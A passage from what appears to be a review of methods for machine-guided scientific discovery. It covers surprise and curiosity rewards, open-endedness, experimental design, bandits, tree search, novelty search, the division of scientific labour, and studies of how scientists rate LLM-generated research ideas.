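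*AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) uses Bayesian surprise to guide an LLM through existing datasets without a research question. The system proposes a hypothesis, writes code to test it and measures how the result changes the model's belief. It estimates that belief by prompting the model several times to judge whether the hypothesis is true. Suppose 8 of 10 answers are "true" before the test. The system starts from an even prior, equivalent to one "true" and one "false" answer, so its estimate is 9/12, or 0.75. It then shows the model the result, collects ten more answers and adds them to the old ones. If none of the new answers is "true", the estimate falls to 9/22, or 0.41, which counts as a surprise because it has crossed 0.5. If three are "true", the estimate is 12/22, or 0.55, and the search gets no reward.

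With 500 hypotheses for each of 21 datasets, this method found 5–29% more surprises than other search methods. People with science degrees were also surprised by about two-thirds of them, but found them no more interesting or useful than hypotheses from searches with other rewards.

Surprise here is measured against the model's beliefs, so a fact that every specialist knows can count as a discovery if the model has it wrong. Agarwal and colleagues accept this as a simplification and expect models' knowledge to approach people's. Another weakness, identified in *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery* (2026), is that the model's prior beliefs stay fixed during the search. If the system finds that a drug fails in one group of patients, the same failure in a similar group can earn the full reward again, even though the first result made it likely. The paper proposes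 updating the beliefs after each test, which raised total surprise by an average of 31% across five fields, by the study's own updated measure.

### Curiosity rewards and compression progress

An artificial agent learns by trying actions and receiving rewards. In many computer games the score changes so rarely that the agent has little to learn from, so programmers add a curiosity reward for finding things out. Krenn and Champion note that agents with such a reward can learn to play many games without using the score.

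Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, describes how he changed his own version of this reward. In 1990 he rewarded an agent in proportion to its prediction error, assuming that a large error meant there was something to learn. That assumption fails for noise. An agent watching random static on a television will predict every frame badly, so it can keep earning rewards forever. Researchers call this the noisy-television problem.

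From 1991, Schmidhuber rewarded improvement in the predictions instead. In 1995 he and his colleagues measured the improvement as the divergence between the agent's beliefs before and after an observation, which other researchers later named Bayesian surprise. His general version uses data compression, because anything that helps to predict data also helps to store it in fewer bits:

reward = C(old model, history) − C(new model, history)

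C is the number of bits a model needs to reproduce everything the agent has observed so far. Both models must be evaluated on the same history; otherwise, the difference in C would partly reflect new data.

Suppose an agent has recorded 1,000 flashes of a light, each red or green, at one bit per flash, and then discovers that the colours repeat every ten flashes. If the rule takes 50 bits to write down and the ten colours take 10, the record shrinks from 1,000 bits to 60, and the agent's reward is the 940 bits saved. The same pattern brings no further reward. Random flashes bring none because no rule shortens their record, and a light that never changes brings almost none because its record was short from the start. Schmidhuber calls an unusually large saving a discovery, and gives the example of Newton's law of gravity, a short rule that compresses many observations of falling objects.

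He extends this account to art, music and jokes, but his evidence about people is mostly anecdotal, and he proposes experiments to test it. No general method can find the shortest description of a set of data, so an agent is rewarded only for regularities that its learning method can detect. The digits of π, for example, look random to a simple statistical learner, although a short program produces them all. The agent is also rewarded only after it has learned something, so it has to estimate where it will make progress when it chooses its next action.

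A poor estimate of progress can cancel the theoretical advantage of rewarding it. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) cites WorldLLM, which uses a language model to revise hypotheses about its surroundings. WorldLLM did better with the older prediction-error reward than with a reward for progress, because progress was hard to estimate.

Amayuelas and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, also argue that most LLM agents are not curious in this sense. Some methods described as curiosity give a bonus for text to which the model itself assigns a low probability. This bonus rewards the surprisal of the model's own output, so it encourages variety without testing whether the agent has learned anything about the world. A curious agent studying a new material would keep several hypotheses, predict what each experiment would show under each hypothesis, run the most informative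 experiment and carry the result into later ones. One objection is that a language model's predictions do improve as results accumulate in its context, the text it is currently working from. Amayuelas and colleagues accept this, but reply that the improvement is lost when the results drop out of the context and does not by itself determine what the agent investigates next.

### Open-endedness

Curiosity rewards apply to one step at a time. In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) instead ask whether a system can keep producing new things indefinitely. They call a system open-ended for a particular observer if the sequence of things it produces is novel and learnable to that observer.

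The observer sees the first t products and predicts a later product, T. The loss ℓ(t, T) measures how wrong the prediction is, and E[ℓ] is its average over chance variation.

- *Novelty:* for every t and every T > t, there is some T′ > T with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]. However hard one product is to predict from what the observer has seen, a harder one comes later.
- *Learnability:* for every T and every t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]. Seeing more of the earlier products always makes a later one easier to predict.

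Hughes and colleagues illustrate this with a student who reads a rival laboratory's papers in order. With some made-up losses, it might look like this:

| The student has read | Loss on paper 4 | Loss on paper 5 | Loss on paper 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper 1 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Papers 1–2 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Papers 1–3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Novelty means that the losses keep rising along each row, with dips allowed, and learnability means that they fall down each column.

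Two examples involving a television show why the definition requires both novelty and learnability. Static is learnable at first, because the observer can work out how often each shade appears. After that, every future frame is equally hard to predict on average, so static does not meet the novelty condition. If someone keeps switching the television to an arbitrary new channel, the observer may keep seeing new things, but the old channels don't help predict the next one, so the learnability condition is not met.

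Whether a system counts as open-ended also depends on the observer. Hughes and colleagues imagine a system that designs aircraft. A mouse may find the designs novel but cannot learn the principles behind them. An engineering student finds them both novel and learnable, so for the student the system is open-ended. An alien with vast knowledge of aircraft understands every design but finds none of them new. The same applies to programs that teach themselves the board game Go. An expert can keep learning from the programs' improving play, an average player eventually cannot follow it, and an observer who already knew the perfect strategy would never see anything new.

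Observers also differ in what they try to predict. The student ignores a paper's font and studies its method, so the loss should count errors about the method. The definition therefore contains no separate measure of interest, because it treats whatever the observer chooses to predict as interesting.

The conditions are very strict if taken literally. A single confusing paper that made the student's predictions worse would violate the learnability condition, so Hughes and colleagues suggest a weaker version that allows this with a small probability. The novelty condition must hold indefinitely, so researchers can never confirm it and can only check whether it holds over a fixed period. For AdA, an agent that learns tasks in a simulated 3D world, novelty began to level off after about a month of training.

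A system can also satisfy both conditions and still miss a great deal. Researchers have beaten strong Go programs with strategies that are simple enough for amateurs to learn but that the programs had not discovered despite extensive self-play.

### Chef Watson

In 2013, a team at IBM built a system, which became known as Chef Watson, that designed recipes using scores for novelty and usefulness, the two parts of the standard definition of creativity (Varshney, Pinel and colleagues, 2013, *A Big Data Approach to Computational Creativity*).

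One program generates thousands or millions of ingredient lists after a user picks a main ingredient, a type of dish and one or more regional cuisines. It measures a dish's novelty as Bayesian surprise, which is how much the dish changes the probability distribution over existing recipes; another tomato pasta, for example, would change it very little.

For usefulness, the program predicts how pleasant the dish will smell, since smell contributes most to flavour. The team fitted a statistical model to 70 pleasantness ratings, using chemical properties such as the number of heavy atoms in a molecule. They then assumed that the pleasantness of a mixture is roughly a weighted sum over its compounds:

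pleasantness(dish) ≈ Σᵢ wᵢ × pleasantness(compound i)

This let them score a dish that nobody had cooked. The program ranks its ideas by surprise, pleasantness and how well the ingredients pair, and a person makes the final choice, usually from the top ten. Varshney and colleagues report that people rated some of the recipes, including a Caymanian plantain dessert, as more creative than existing ones online, but they give no scores. The survey *Creativity and Machine Learning* (2021) notes a mathematical limit on how far a system can maximise quality and Bayesian surprise together.

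A scientific version would have to replace "pleasant" with "true and important", which is much harder to score. A smell is pleasant because people find it so, and their reactions take seconds to collect and are fairly consistent across cultures. The truth of a hypothesis doesn't depend on people's reactions. Semmelweis's colleagues rejected his hypothesis that handwashing would prevent childbed fever, and he was right. The pleasantness of a dish can also be roughly estimated from its ingredients, whereas changing one word can make a true hypothesis false. Importance takes even longer to judge, because it depends on what other scientists later do with the idea.

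### High scores for the wrong reasons

When a quantity is only a stand-in for what people want, a program that maximises it may raise the score without producing anything they want. Gibberish scores high on distance, noise scores high on surprisal and prediction error, and an endless supply of easy puzzles can score high on compression progress. Krenn and Champion warn of this danger, known as Goodhart's law, in any attempt to optimise the rules of research.

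Bayesian surprise can reward mistakes, because a faulty experiment may overturn a correct belief. Agarwal and colleagues had 175 of their system's experiments on one dataset checked by two people, who judged that the code had implemented about 98% of them faithfully. Suppose the same rate held for 1,000 hypotheses, of which only 10 were truly surprising. If every faulty test looked like a surprise, the system would report about 20 errors alongside 10 real finds. Errors make up a larger share of the highest scores when real surprises are rarer, so researchers need to repeat surprising tests before believing the results.

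### What the measures leave out

Psychologists who study interest say that for an idea to interest people, it must be novel and complex, and they must feel that they could understand it. Learnability is a similar requirement, but it only requires better predictions, and people can predict what something will do without understanding why. For example, Krenn and his colleagues used a program to design gravitational-wave detectors that are, in theory, more sensitive than those designed by people. They could calculate how the designs would perform, but after half a year of analysis they still could not explain the overall idea behind them.

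The measures also don't account for importance. One bit of Bayesian surprise about a coin counts the same as one bit about whether a vaccine works. Hughes and colleagues warn that an open-ended system exploring all of mathematics or all proteins might end up producing obscure theorems or useless molecules, all novel and learnable. To prevent this, someone has to tell the system what matters, and Hughes and colleagues consider how to do so without ending its open-endedness an unsolved problem.

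Fertility, the capacity of an idea to lead to others, is even harder to measure because most of the evidence comes later. The early steps towards a distant goal may look nothing like the goal, so a program that scores ideas by their resemblance to it can discard the ones that lead there. Compression progress scores an idea on the observations collected so far, so a score calculated when Kekulé proposed his ring structure for benzene would not have included the aromatic chemistry that followed.

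## Models of research strategy: which question, which experiment, when to stop

A score can rank ideas, but a scientist also has to decide whether a question is worth her time, which test to run first and when to stop testing. Statisticians, computer scientists and philosophers have each modelled part of this problem. Their models give exact answers once someone has listed the options and estimated the odds, which is often the hard part in research.

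### Choosing the next experiment

In 1956 the statistician Dennis Lindley described how to compare experiments by the information they should yield, as *Bayesian Adaptive Exploration* recounts. Nobody knows beforehand what an experiment will show, so the scientist averages over its possible results. The expected information gain (EIG) of an experiment e is the average reduction in uncertainty that it promises before anyone runs it:

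EIG(e) = H(now) − Σᵧ p(y | e) × H(after y)

The sum runs over the possible results y, and H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits: H = −Σₕ p(h) × log₂ p(h). EIG also equals the average Bayesian surprise the experiment will produce.

Suppose a cell culture has died, and a biologist considers three explanations: microbes in the growth medium (H1, probability 1/2), an overheated incubator (H2, 1/4) and a virus in the cells (H3, 1/4). She assumes that exactly one of them is true, so her uncertainty is 1.5 bits. She has two tests.

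| | Test A: is it H1? | Test B: is it H2? |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | 4 days | 1 day |
| Expected information gain | 1 bit | 0.81 bits |
| Expected gain per day | 0.25 bits | 0.81 bits |
| Average time to an answer if she runs it first | 4.5 days | 4 days |

If she starts with A, half the time she has her answer after four days, and otherwise she also needs B, for a total of five days, so the average is 4.5 days. If she starts with B, she has a one-in-four chance of finishing in a day and otherwise needs five, so the average is 4 days. Test A is more informative, but B is the better test to start with because it takes one day instead of four.

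She may not need both tests. Suppose B rules out the incubator. The probability of H1 is now 2/3, so if she replaces the medium without testing it, she has a one-in-three chance of being wrong. Her expected loss is a third of the time that mistake would waste, so the four-day test is worth running only if the mistake would waste more than 12 days. If it would waste 30 days, her expected loss is 10 days and she should run the test. If it would waste 6 days, her expected loss is 2 days and she should stop testing and replace the medium.

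King reports that Adam, the robot laboratory that studied yeast, worked in a similar way, selecting experiments to discriminate among competing hypotheses, running them and revising the probabilities of the hypotheses. The calculation can be a serious obstacle for larger models because it contains an average inside an average. With 10,000 simulated results and 100 sampled hypotheses for each, a program needs a million evaluations to score one candidate experiment. *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (Rainforth, Foster and colleagues, 2023) reviews faster methods that have made the approach much more practical.

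They also note that a scientist can define EIG for almost anything she wants to learn about, from a physical constant to the best setting of a machine. But she has to choose the question first. She can use EIG to compare experiments as ways of answering it, but not to judge whether it is worth asking.

### When the true hypothesis is missing

Now suppose that all three of the biologist's explanations are wrong, and a new batch of plastic dishes has poisoned the cells. Test A correctly finds no microbes, and test B correctly finds a normal temperature. But she gave bad dishes a prior of zero, so all the probability moves to H3, and after five days she is certain that the cells have a virus.

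The calculation also gives her no reason to check. Her uncertainty is now zero, so every further experiment has an EIG of zero, including a direct test for the virus that would expose the mistake. A program that stopped when every EIG was zero would stop here and report that it had gained the full 1.5 bits.

Rainforth and colleagues describe a similar failure in a very common statistical model. If a pharmacologist assumes that a drug's effect changes in a straight line with the dose, EIG is always highest at the extreme doses. She will therefore keep testing the smallest and largest doses, and if the effect peaks between them, she will never see it. A wrong model does more damage here than in ordinary statistics because it also determines which data she collects.

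*Metrics for Bayesian Optimal Experiment Design under Model Misspecification* (2023) proposes two further measures. One scores an experiment by the information it gains or loses relative to a true model, and the other favours experiments that would reveal a failure of the current model. Calculating the first requires specifying what the true model might be, so it protects best against errors people have already imagined. A simpler safeguard is for the biologist to keep some of her budget for testing the surviving hypothesis directly.

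### Exploration against exploitation

Some researchers care less about which hypothesis is true than about finding something that works. They must trade off exploitation, using the option that looks best so far, against exploration, trying others that might be better. Mathematicians study this as the multi-armed bandit problem, named after slot machines. A gambler has several machines with unknown odds, and each pull can win her money and also gives her evidence about that machine's odds.

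The right balance between trying new methods and using proven ones depends on how much time is left. Suppose a laboratory's usual way of growing crystals works 60% of the time, and a new method is equally likely to work 90% or 10% of the time. With one run left, the laboratory should use the old method, since the new one has only a 50% chance of working. With 100 runs left, it should test the new method first. Ten trials will produce one fewer crystal on average than the old method would, and will almost certainly show which success rate is the true one. If it is 90%, using the new method for the other 90 runs yields 27 extra crystals. There is an even chance of that, so the expected net gain from testing is about 12.5 crystals.

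With many options, this calculation becomes difficult, and researchers often use a simpler rule that adds a bonus for uncertainty:

score = average success so far + √(2 ln t / n)

Here t is the total number of trials and n is the number of trials of this option. If one method has succeeded in 60 of 100 trials and another in 5 of 10, their scores are 0.91 and 1.47, so the laboratory tries the second method next. The second method's bonus shrinks as it is tried more often, and if it is really worse, the laboratory soon goes back to the first.

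King's second robot scientist, Eve, worked on a similar problem in drug discovery, using each round of results to choose the next compounds to test. Bandit rules suit such work because the options are known and the results come back quickly. For research in general, shash42's blog post *Scientific discovery as a training environment for Superintelligence* points out that outside rewards, such as evidence that a discovery mattered, arrive late and are noisy. It also says that language models asked to plan research in 2025 proposed far too many experiments, and inefficient ones, though this is the blogger's impression and not a measurement.

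### Planning several steps ahead

A bandit's options stay the same whatever the gambler does. Research is different, because building a microscope makes new experiments possible. The standard model for such cases is the partially observable Markov decision process, in which an agent cannot see the true state of the world and acts on its belief b, a probability for each possible state. The value of holding a belief is

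V(b) = maxₐ [ r(b, a) + Σₒ p(o | b, a) × V(b′) ]

For each action a, the agent adds the immediate reward r (negative if the action costs something) to the average value of the beliefs b′ it might hold after the observation o. It then picks the action with the highest total. Building the microscope costs money and provides no information by itself, but it can be the best action if it leads to valuable beliefs later.

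Rainforth and colleagues point out that choosing a series of experiments is a problem of this type, with information as the reward. The usual shortcut of picking the experiment with the highest expected information gain now can go wrong. Suppose a doctor wants to know whether two patients have the same strain of a virus, and each patient is equally likely to have either of two strains, independently of the other. Testing one patient gives 0 bits about that question, while testing both gives 1 bit. A program that looked only one step ahead would therefore prefer a questionnaire worth 0.1 bits to either test.

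Planning further ahead quickly requires much more computation. A laboratory with ten possible experiments, each with two possible results, has about 10 trillion paths to consider over ten steps. One solution is to train a neural network beforehand on simulated experiments to select good sequences of them. Given the experiments and results so far, the network then immediately outputs the next experiment. But this needs a good simulator, and Rainforth and colleagues say that long sequences and complicated models are still difficult.

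### Tree search and AlphaGo

Go presents the same difficulty on a larger scale, with around 250 legal moves in a typical position. AlphaGo, a program built by the company DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in 2016. It used Monte Carlo tree search, which spends most of its effort on promising lines of play:

1. Starting from the current position, the program follows moves it has already considered. At each position s, it picks the move a with the highest value of Q(s, a) + c × P(s, a) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a)).
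2. When it reaches the edge of what it has explored, it adds a new position.
3. It evaluates that position by combining a neural network's estimate of who will win with the result of a fast simulated game.
4. It uses the evaluation to update Q and N for every move on the path, then starts again.

Q is the average evaluation of a move so far. P is the probability that a network trained on human games gives to the move, N(s, a) is how often the search has tried it, N(s) is the total number of tries for all moves in that position, and c controls how much the search explores. Suppose c is 1 and the search has made 100 tries in a position. Move X has Q = 0.52, P = 0.5 and 79 tries, so it scores 0.52 + 0.0625 = 0.58. Move Y has Q = 0.50, P = 0.1 and 9 tries, so it scores 0.50 + 0.10 = 0.60. The program tries Y next, although X has a slightly higher average evaluation so far. When its time runs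 out, it plays the move it has tried most often.

In the second game against Lee, AlphaGo played its 37th move on the fifth line from the edge, where professionals would hardly ever play in that position. Some commentators thought it was a mistake, but AlphaGo won the game. DeepMind later reported that the network trained on human games had given a person about a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing the move. That low probability, P, made the search less likely to explore the move, but the evaluations outweighed it. So a program trained on human examples can find good ideas that people would almost never have, provided that it can evaluate them independently. In Boden's terms this was exploration, since the rules of Go had always allowed the move.

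Scientists rarely have what made that evaluation possible.

- *Fixed rules.* AlphaGo knew exactly what position each move would produce. A scientist often runs an experiment because she does not know what it will do.
- *Cheap simulation.* The program could play out thousands of games before choosing a move. A chemist can simulate a reaction, but the simulation only shows what follows from the theory built into it, so she still needs the laboratory to find out whether the theory is wrong.
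- *A clear winner.* Every game of Go ends in a result. A research project may end with a puzzling measurement whose importance nobody recognises for decades.

Science is easier than Go in one respect, because experiments can be noisy and hard to interpret, but no opponent chooses the results to defeat the scientist. King describes nature as honest in this sense. Parts of mathematics resemble Go much more closely, because the rules are fixed and a program can check a proof. For other fields, researchers can test planning in artificial worlds whose rules are known to the designers but must be worked out by the model.

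### Goals that mislead

AlphaGo could estimate whether a move brought it closer to winning. When a goal is very distant, such estimates can be misleading. The computer scientists Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley showed this with simulated robots in a maze. They evolved neural networks to control the robots, first by keeping the networks whose robots finished nearest the exit. In a hard maze, the robots that got nearest were in dead ends, and this method succeeded in only 3 of 40 runs.

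Lehman and Stanley then ignored the exit and kept the robots that finished somewhere new. They measured a robot's novelty as the average distance from its final position x to the k nearest final positions, xᵢ, of other robots:

novelty(x) = (1/k) × Σᵢ distance(x, xᵢ)

This method, called novelty search, solved the maze in 39 of 40 runs. Once earlier robots had bumped into all the nearby walls, a robot could do something new only by getting past them, so the search gradually reached the whole maze, including the exit.

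Stanley draws a much broader conclusion, which *Why Greatness Cannot Be Interpolated* (Budd and Scarfe, 2026) sets out. He argues that ambitious goals are deceptive because some of the stepping stones towards them look unrelated, and usually nobody can identify them in advance. YouTube, for example, started as a video dating site. He therefore recommends searching for novelty instead of pursuing the objective.

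Examples like YouTube are weak evidence for this, because people remember the detours that led somewhere and forget the far larger number that did not. Aiming at a discovery also works sometimes. Crick and Watson set out to find the structure of DNA and found it, but they had X-ray photographs and knew the chemical components, so some of the intermediate steps were already known. Stanley's argument is more convincing for a goal like building a transistor in 1800, when nobody could have said what to study first.

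A more serious objection is the number of experiments novelty search may need. Lehman and Stanley allowed each search up to 250,000 simulated runs. A laboratory that did one experiment a day would need 685 years to do that many, and 68 years to do a tenth of them. Novelty search also works better in an enclosed space. When Lehman and Stanley opened the outside of the maze, robots could keep finding new places by wandering away, and the method rarely reached the exit. Most scientific fields are open in the same way. In chemistry, for example, there is no limit to the number of compounds nobody has made. Budd and Scarfe themselves argue that creative exploration has to respect the constraints of its domain and cannot simply be random.

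The case for novelty is therefore strongest where trials are cheap, as in generating ideas or running simulations. A laboratory can collect a wide variety of candidates this way, then choose the few it will test by their cost and the information it expects from them. It could still discard a candidate that would have led to an important discovery, but testing many more to avoid this could exhaust its budget.

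### Dividing the work among scientists

A scientific community can reasonably support work on an unlikely idea even when it would be unreasonable for a single scientist to pursue it. In the 1920s and 1930s, most geologists thought that physics had ruled out continental drift, but Alexander du Toit and a few others kept developing it. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) argues that science was better off because they persisted, whether or not it was reasonable for them as individuals.

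In his model, N chemists want to find the structure of a molecule and can use either of two methods. If n of them use a method, its chance of success is p × (1 − e⁻ᵏⁿ), where p is the most it could ever achieve and k is how quickly extra people help. Kitcher assumes for simplicity that the methods cannot both succeed. The number of chemists who should use the likelier method is then

n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

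With 100 chemists, p₁ = 0.6, p₂ = 0.3 and k = 0.1, the community has a 60% chance of success if every chemist chooses the better method. The formula assigns about 53 chemists to the better method and 47 to the other.

If the chemists only want to win a prize, and everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of getting it, a chemist will leave a crowded method for a less promising one when having fewer competitors gives her a better chance of winning. Kitcher shows that the number of chemists on the likely method settles near p₁N / (p₁ + p₂), or about two-thirds of them.

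| Chemists on the likely / unlikely method | Chance that the community succeeds |
|---|---|
| 100 / 0 (everyone picks the better method) | 60.0% |
| 53 / 47 (best split) | 89.4% |
| 68 / 32 (everyone wants the prize) | 88.7% |

Ambition works almost as well as perfect planning here, but it can fail in another case Kitcher considers, where a method progresses slowly until enough people join. Suppose that each method needs 20 people to reach its full potential and that all 100 chemists are using the likely one. Each has a 0.6% chance of the prize. A chemist who switched alone would have a 0.2% chance, so nobody switches. If the head of a laboratory moved ten people to the other method together, each would have a 1.5% chance. Kitcher concludes that a little autocracy in laboratories can make a community more flexible.

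This problem could be extreme for a programmer who runs 100 copies of one AI scientist, because copies with the same evidence will tend to rank the methods the same way. But she can solve it more easily than a scientific community can, by assigning some copies to the unlikely method.

Michael Strevens extended Kitcher's approach to explain the priority rule, which gives nearly all the credit for a discovery to the first person to make it. In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), he argues that the rule suits science because making the same discovery again adds little benefit to society. Scientists who are rewarded only for being first have a reason to avoid races they will probably lose.

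How much it helps to divide scientists well between programmes depends heavily on the assumptions. In *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, Rubin and Schneider use a version in which both programmes can succeed. The better one succeeds with probability n/(n + 10) and the other with probability m/(m + 50), where n and m are the numbers of scientists working on each. With 100 scientists, the best split is 70 to 30, which gives a 92.2% chance of at least one success, compared with 90.9% if everybody joins the better programme. This gain is much smaller than in the Kitcher example.

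Kitcher and Strevens also assume that scientists can estimate the odds and see where others are working. Kitcher calls the first assumption an idealisation. Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon object, on the project page *Division of Cognitive Labor*, that slightly weakening two key assumptions changes the models' behaviour, so the models can't be used to show that the priority rule produces the best division of labour. Strevens's later paper, *Herding and the quest for credit* (2013), examines ways the rule might fail.

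Credit does not always go to whoever deserves it, either. In Rubin and Schneider's simulation, scientists credit whichever discoverer they hear about first, so when two people make the same discovery, the better-connected one is more likely to get the credit. Scientists from a small minority group then choose programmes partly by where people like them have received credit, and a community that starts at the 70–30 split soon moves away from it.

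In practice, scientists who lose a race also keep more of the credit than the priority rule implies. Stein (2021), in work with Ryan Hill on structural biology, found that teams beaten to a result were only 2.5% less likely to publish and received 20% fewer citations. A runner-up who keeps most of the credit has less reason to leave a crowded race, so the rule may spread scientists across projects less than Strevens's argument suggests.

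The models also leave out the work of checking results. Kitcher assumes that everyone can tell whether an answer is correct as soon as somebody produces it. Romero (2017), in *Novelty vs. Replicability*, argues that the defence of the priority rule depends on findings being replicable, but the rule discourages scientists from replicating them. A chemist who repeats a rival's experiment gets little credit if the result holds up, even though other chemists need to know whether it does before deciding what to work on next.

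## What scientists say when they judge machine ideas

No formula can yet measure how important an idea is, so researchers usually evaluate language models' ideas by asking scientists to rate them. The ratings depend heavily on what the raters can see, and a proposal that looks exciting on paper may look much worse once somebody has tried it.

### The Stanford experiments

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto of Stanford University ran the first large direct comparison of machine and human research ideas. The ideas were about natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with written and spoken language. Forty-nine researchers wrote ideas on seven topics, such as how to make language models more factual or less biased, and a system built on the LLM Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced ideas on the same topics. Then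 79 researchers reviewed the ideas without knowing which came from the machine. They judged the machine's ideas to be more novel than the human ideas and slightly less feasible.

These reviewers had to guess whether the proposed methods would work. To find out, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers for *The Ideation–Execution Gap* and randomly assigned each of them one idea from their preferred topics. Twenty-four of the ideas came from the machine and 19 from people. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours each writing code, running experiments and reporting the results in a short paper. They could change details such as the dataset, but not the method. A panel of 58 reviewers then scored the finished projects, again without knowing where the ideas came from.

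| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Machine ideas, before | Machine ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores for the machine's ideas fell by between one and two points on every measure, while those for the human ideas fell only on the overall score. The difference between these drops is statistically significant. But when Si and colleagues averaged the reviews for each idea, none of the remaining differences between human and machine ideas was significant, because there were only 43 projects. So there is good evidence that the machine's early lead disappeared, but only weak evidence that the human ideas were better.

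Si and colleagues read the reviews to find out why the scores fell. Before the experiments, reviewers often assumed that a method would work and judged how exciting it would be if it did. Afterwards they could see the results, and they also noticed weaknesses they had overlooked in the proposals, such as missing comparisons with other methods and high computing costs. Six machine ideas had also called for native speakers or other experts to judge a model's output. The researchers used automatic scoring instead to save time and money, which removed a selling point, but leaving out those six ideas did not change the conclusions.

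The correlations between the scores for a proposal and the scores for the finished project were mostly weak, and for excitement about machine ideas the correlation was moderately negative. This is a problem for any study that stops at the proposal stage, as most do.

The experiment covered only ideas for new ways of prompting a language model, which kept the projects cheap and short. In a field such as chemistry, where a failed experiment can take months of laboratory time, the gap between proposal and result could be larger or smaller.

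### Ratings from research group leaders

Many of the Stanford reviewers were PhD students. The reviewers in *Generating Interesting Scientific Ideas using Knowledge Graphs and LLMs* (Gu and Krenn, 2024) were more senior. They were 110 research group leaders in the Max Planck Society, a large German research organisation. All but six worked at natural-science institutes.

SciMuse gave GPT-4 the titles of recent papers by a research group leader and a possible collaborator, and asked it for a surprising joint project. For two-thirds of the ideas, it also supplied a pair of concepts from a knowledge graph built from 58 million papers. The group leaders rated 4,451 ideas from 1 ("not interesting") to 5 ("very interesting"). The average was 2.40 and the most common rating was 1, but a quarter of the ideas received a 4 or a 5. A group leader would therefore have to read about four suggestions to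 find one that interested her, which may be worth the time.

The knowledge graph did not help. Ideas based on random pairs of concepts averaged 2.45, those based on titles alone averaged 2.41, and those based on pairs that a program expected to attract many citations averaged 2.35. Heavily cited concepts tended to produce less interesting ideas, perhaps because experts had already heard many suggestions about them. Group leaders also gave lower ratings when the proposed collaborator worked in a distant field. Gu and Krenn point out that these projects were also further from the rater's own work, so the lower ratings could reflect either a dislike of the distance between the fields or a preference for the rater's own subject.

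The low average of 2.40 is hard to interpret because the main survey included no human ideas for comparison. Gu and Krenn later added a small test in which seven PhD students wrote 148 ideas for six of the group leaders, all in physics-related fields. The students had ten minutes for each idea and no internet access. The group leaders, who did not know the source of each idea, rated the students' ideas 2.47 on average, GPT-4's 2.50 and the newer GPT-5.2's 2.58. These differences are too small to distinguish from chance. Group leaders apparently find most quick suggestions dull, whether a person or a model wrote them. People seldom choose a project in ten minutes, so the test does not compare the models with scientists at their best.

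The results in astronomy are also middling. *Can large language models generate novel scientific ideas?* (2026) describes AstroInsight, a system for proposing studies of the huge datasets that telescopes and satellites collect. Human experts and language models both gave its draft proposals a little over 3 out of 6 for novelty. On several topics, its ideas matched or exceeded human ones for originality and feasibility. But experts validate the ideas as part of the system, so the scores partly reflect the experts' work.

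### A survey of 6,749 scientists

The largest study of this kind went to people who already knew each problem well. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, collected 121,640 recent preprints, which are papers that authors post online before peer review. The preprints came from biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. The survey then worked as follows:

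1. A language model extracted the puzzle that each paper addressed, some background facts and the authors' own hypotheses.
2. The team discarded any puzzle or background that gave the authors' hypotheses away.
3. Using only the puzzle and the background, 26 models proposed hypotheses. Nineteen were ordinary chat models, five were reasoning models and two were "deep research" systems that search the web.
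4. An author of the paper received five of the machine hypotheses, chosen to be as different from one another as possible. She rated each from 1 to 9 for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and her willingness to adopt it.

In one example, the models had to suggest why borrowers repay small loans more reliably when group members are liable for one another's debts. They did not see the human hypothesis, which is that members watch and pressure one another.

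Of the 112,101 scientists who received an invitation, 6,749 (about 6%) took part. Bao and colleagues analysed 25,139 sets of ratings from 5,259 of them. Respondents resembled non-respondents in career length, publications, citations and previous use of AI. Their opinions of AI may still have differed, since scientists who are curious or angry about AI have more reason to spend 15 minutes on such a survey.

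Bao and colleagues compared the embeddings of hypotheses for the same paper and found that those from chat models clustered together, even when the models came from different companies. A scientist who asks several chat models for ideas may therefore get several versions of the same one. The reasoning models' hypotheses differed more from one another, from those of the chat models and from those of people. The comparison could not establish whether reasoning models or people produce the wider range of hypotheses. It also relies on embeddings, which can be similar even for opposite claims.

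Scientists rarely propose null hypotheses, which claim that there is no effect or no relationship, for example that joint liability makes no difference to repayment. Every model proposed them even less often, including the systems that could search the web. Bao and colleagues attribute this to the training text. Journals prefer positive findings, so scientists leave many failed experiments unpublished, and a model has little text from which to learn what does not work.

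This explanation is plausible, but the comparison was not quite fair. The human hypotheses came from finished papers, whose authors had already seen their results and could adjust what they claimed to have expected. The models were given only a puzzle, and a question such as "Why do joint-liability loans achieve higher repayment rates?" implies that the effect is real. Asking the models directly for reasons to doubt an effect would test whether they cannot propose null hypotheses or just rarely do so unprompted.

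### What the scientists preferred

Bao and colleagues also calculated which qualities made scientists more willing to adopt an idea. With the other ratings held equal, an extra point for probability raised willingness by 0.31 points on average, compared with 0.13 for feasibility and 0.12 for novelty. Biologists and medical researchers put more weight on probability than social scientists did, possibly because they lose more when an experiment fails.

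Scientists also preferred ideas that resembled their own. When a machine hypothesis was 0.1 more similar to a scientist's own, on a scale where 1 means identical embeddings, the scientist's willingness to adopt it was 0.13 points higher, after accounting for their other ratings. Scientists also tended to rate such ideas as more probable and less novel. Bao and colleagues treat this preference as a bias. It may be one, but many of the scientists had already tested their own hypotheses when they filled in the survey, so they could have had good evidence for similar ideas.

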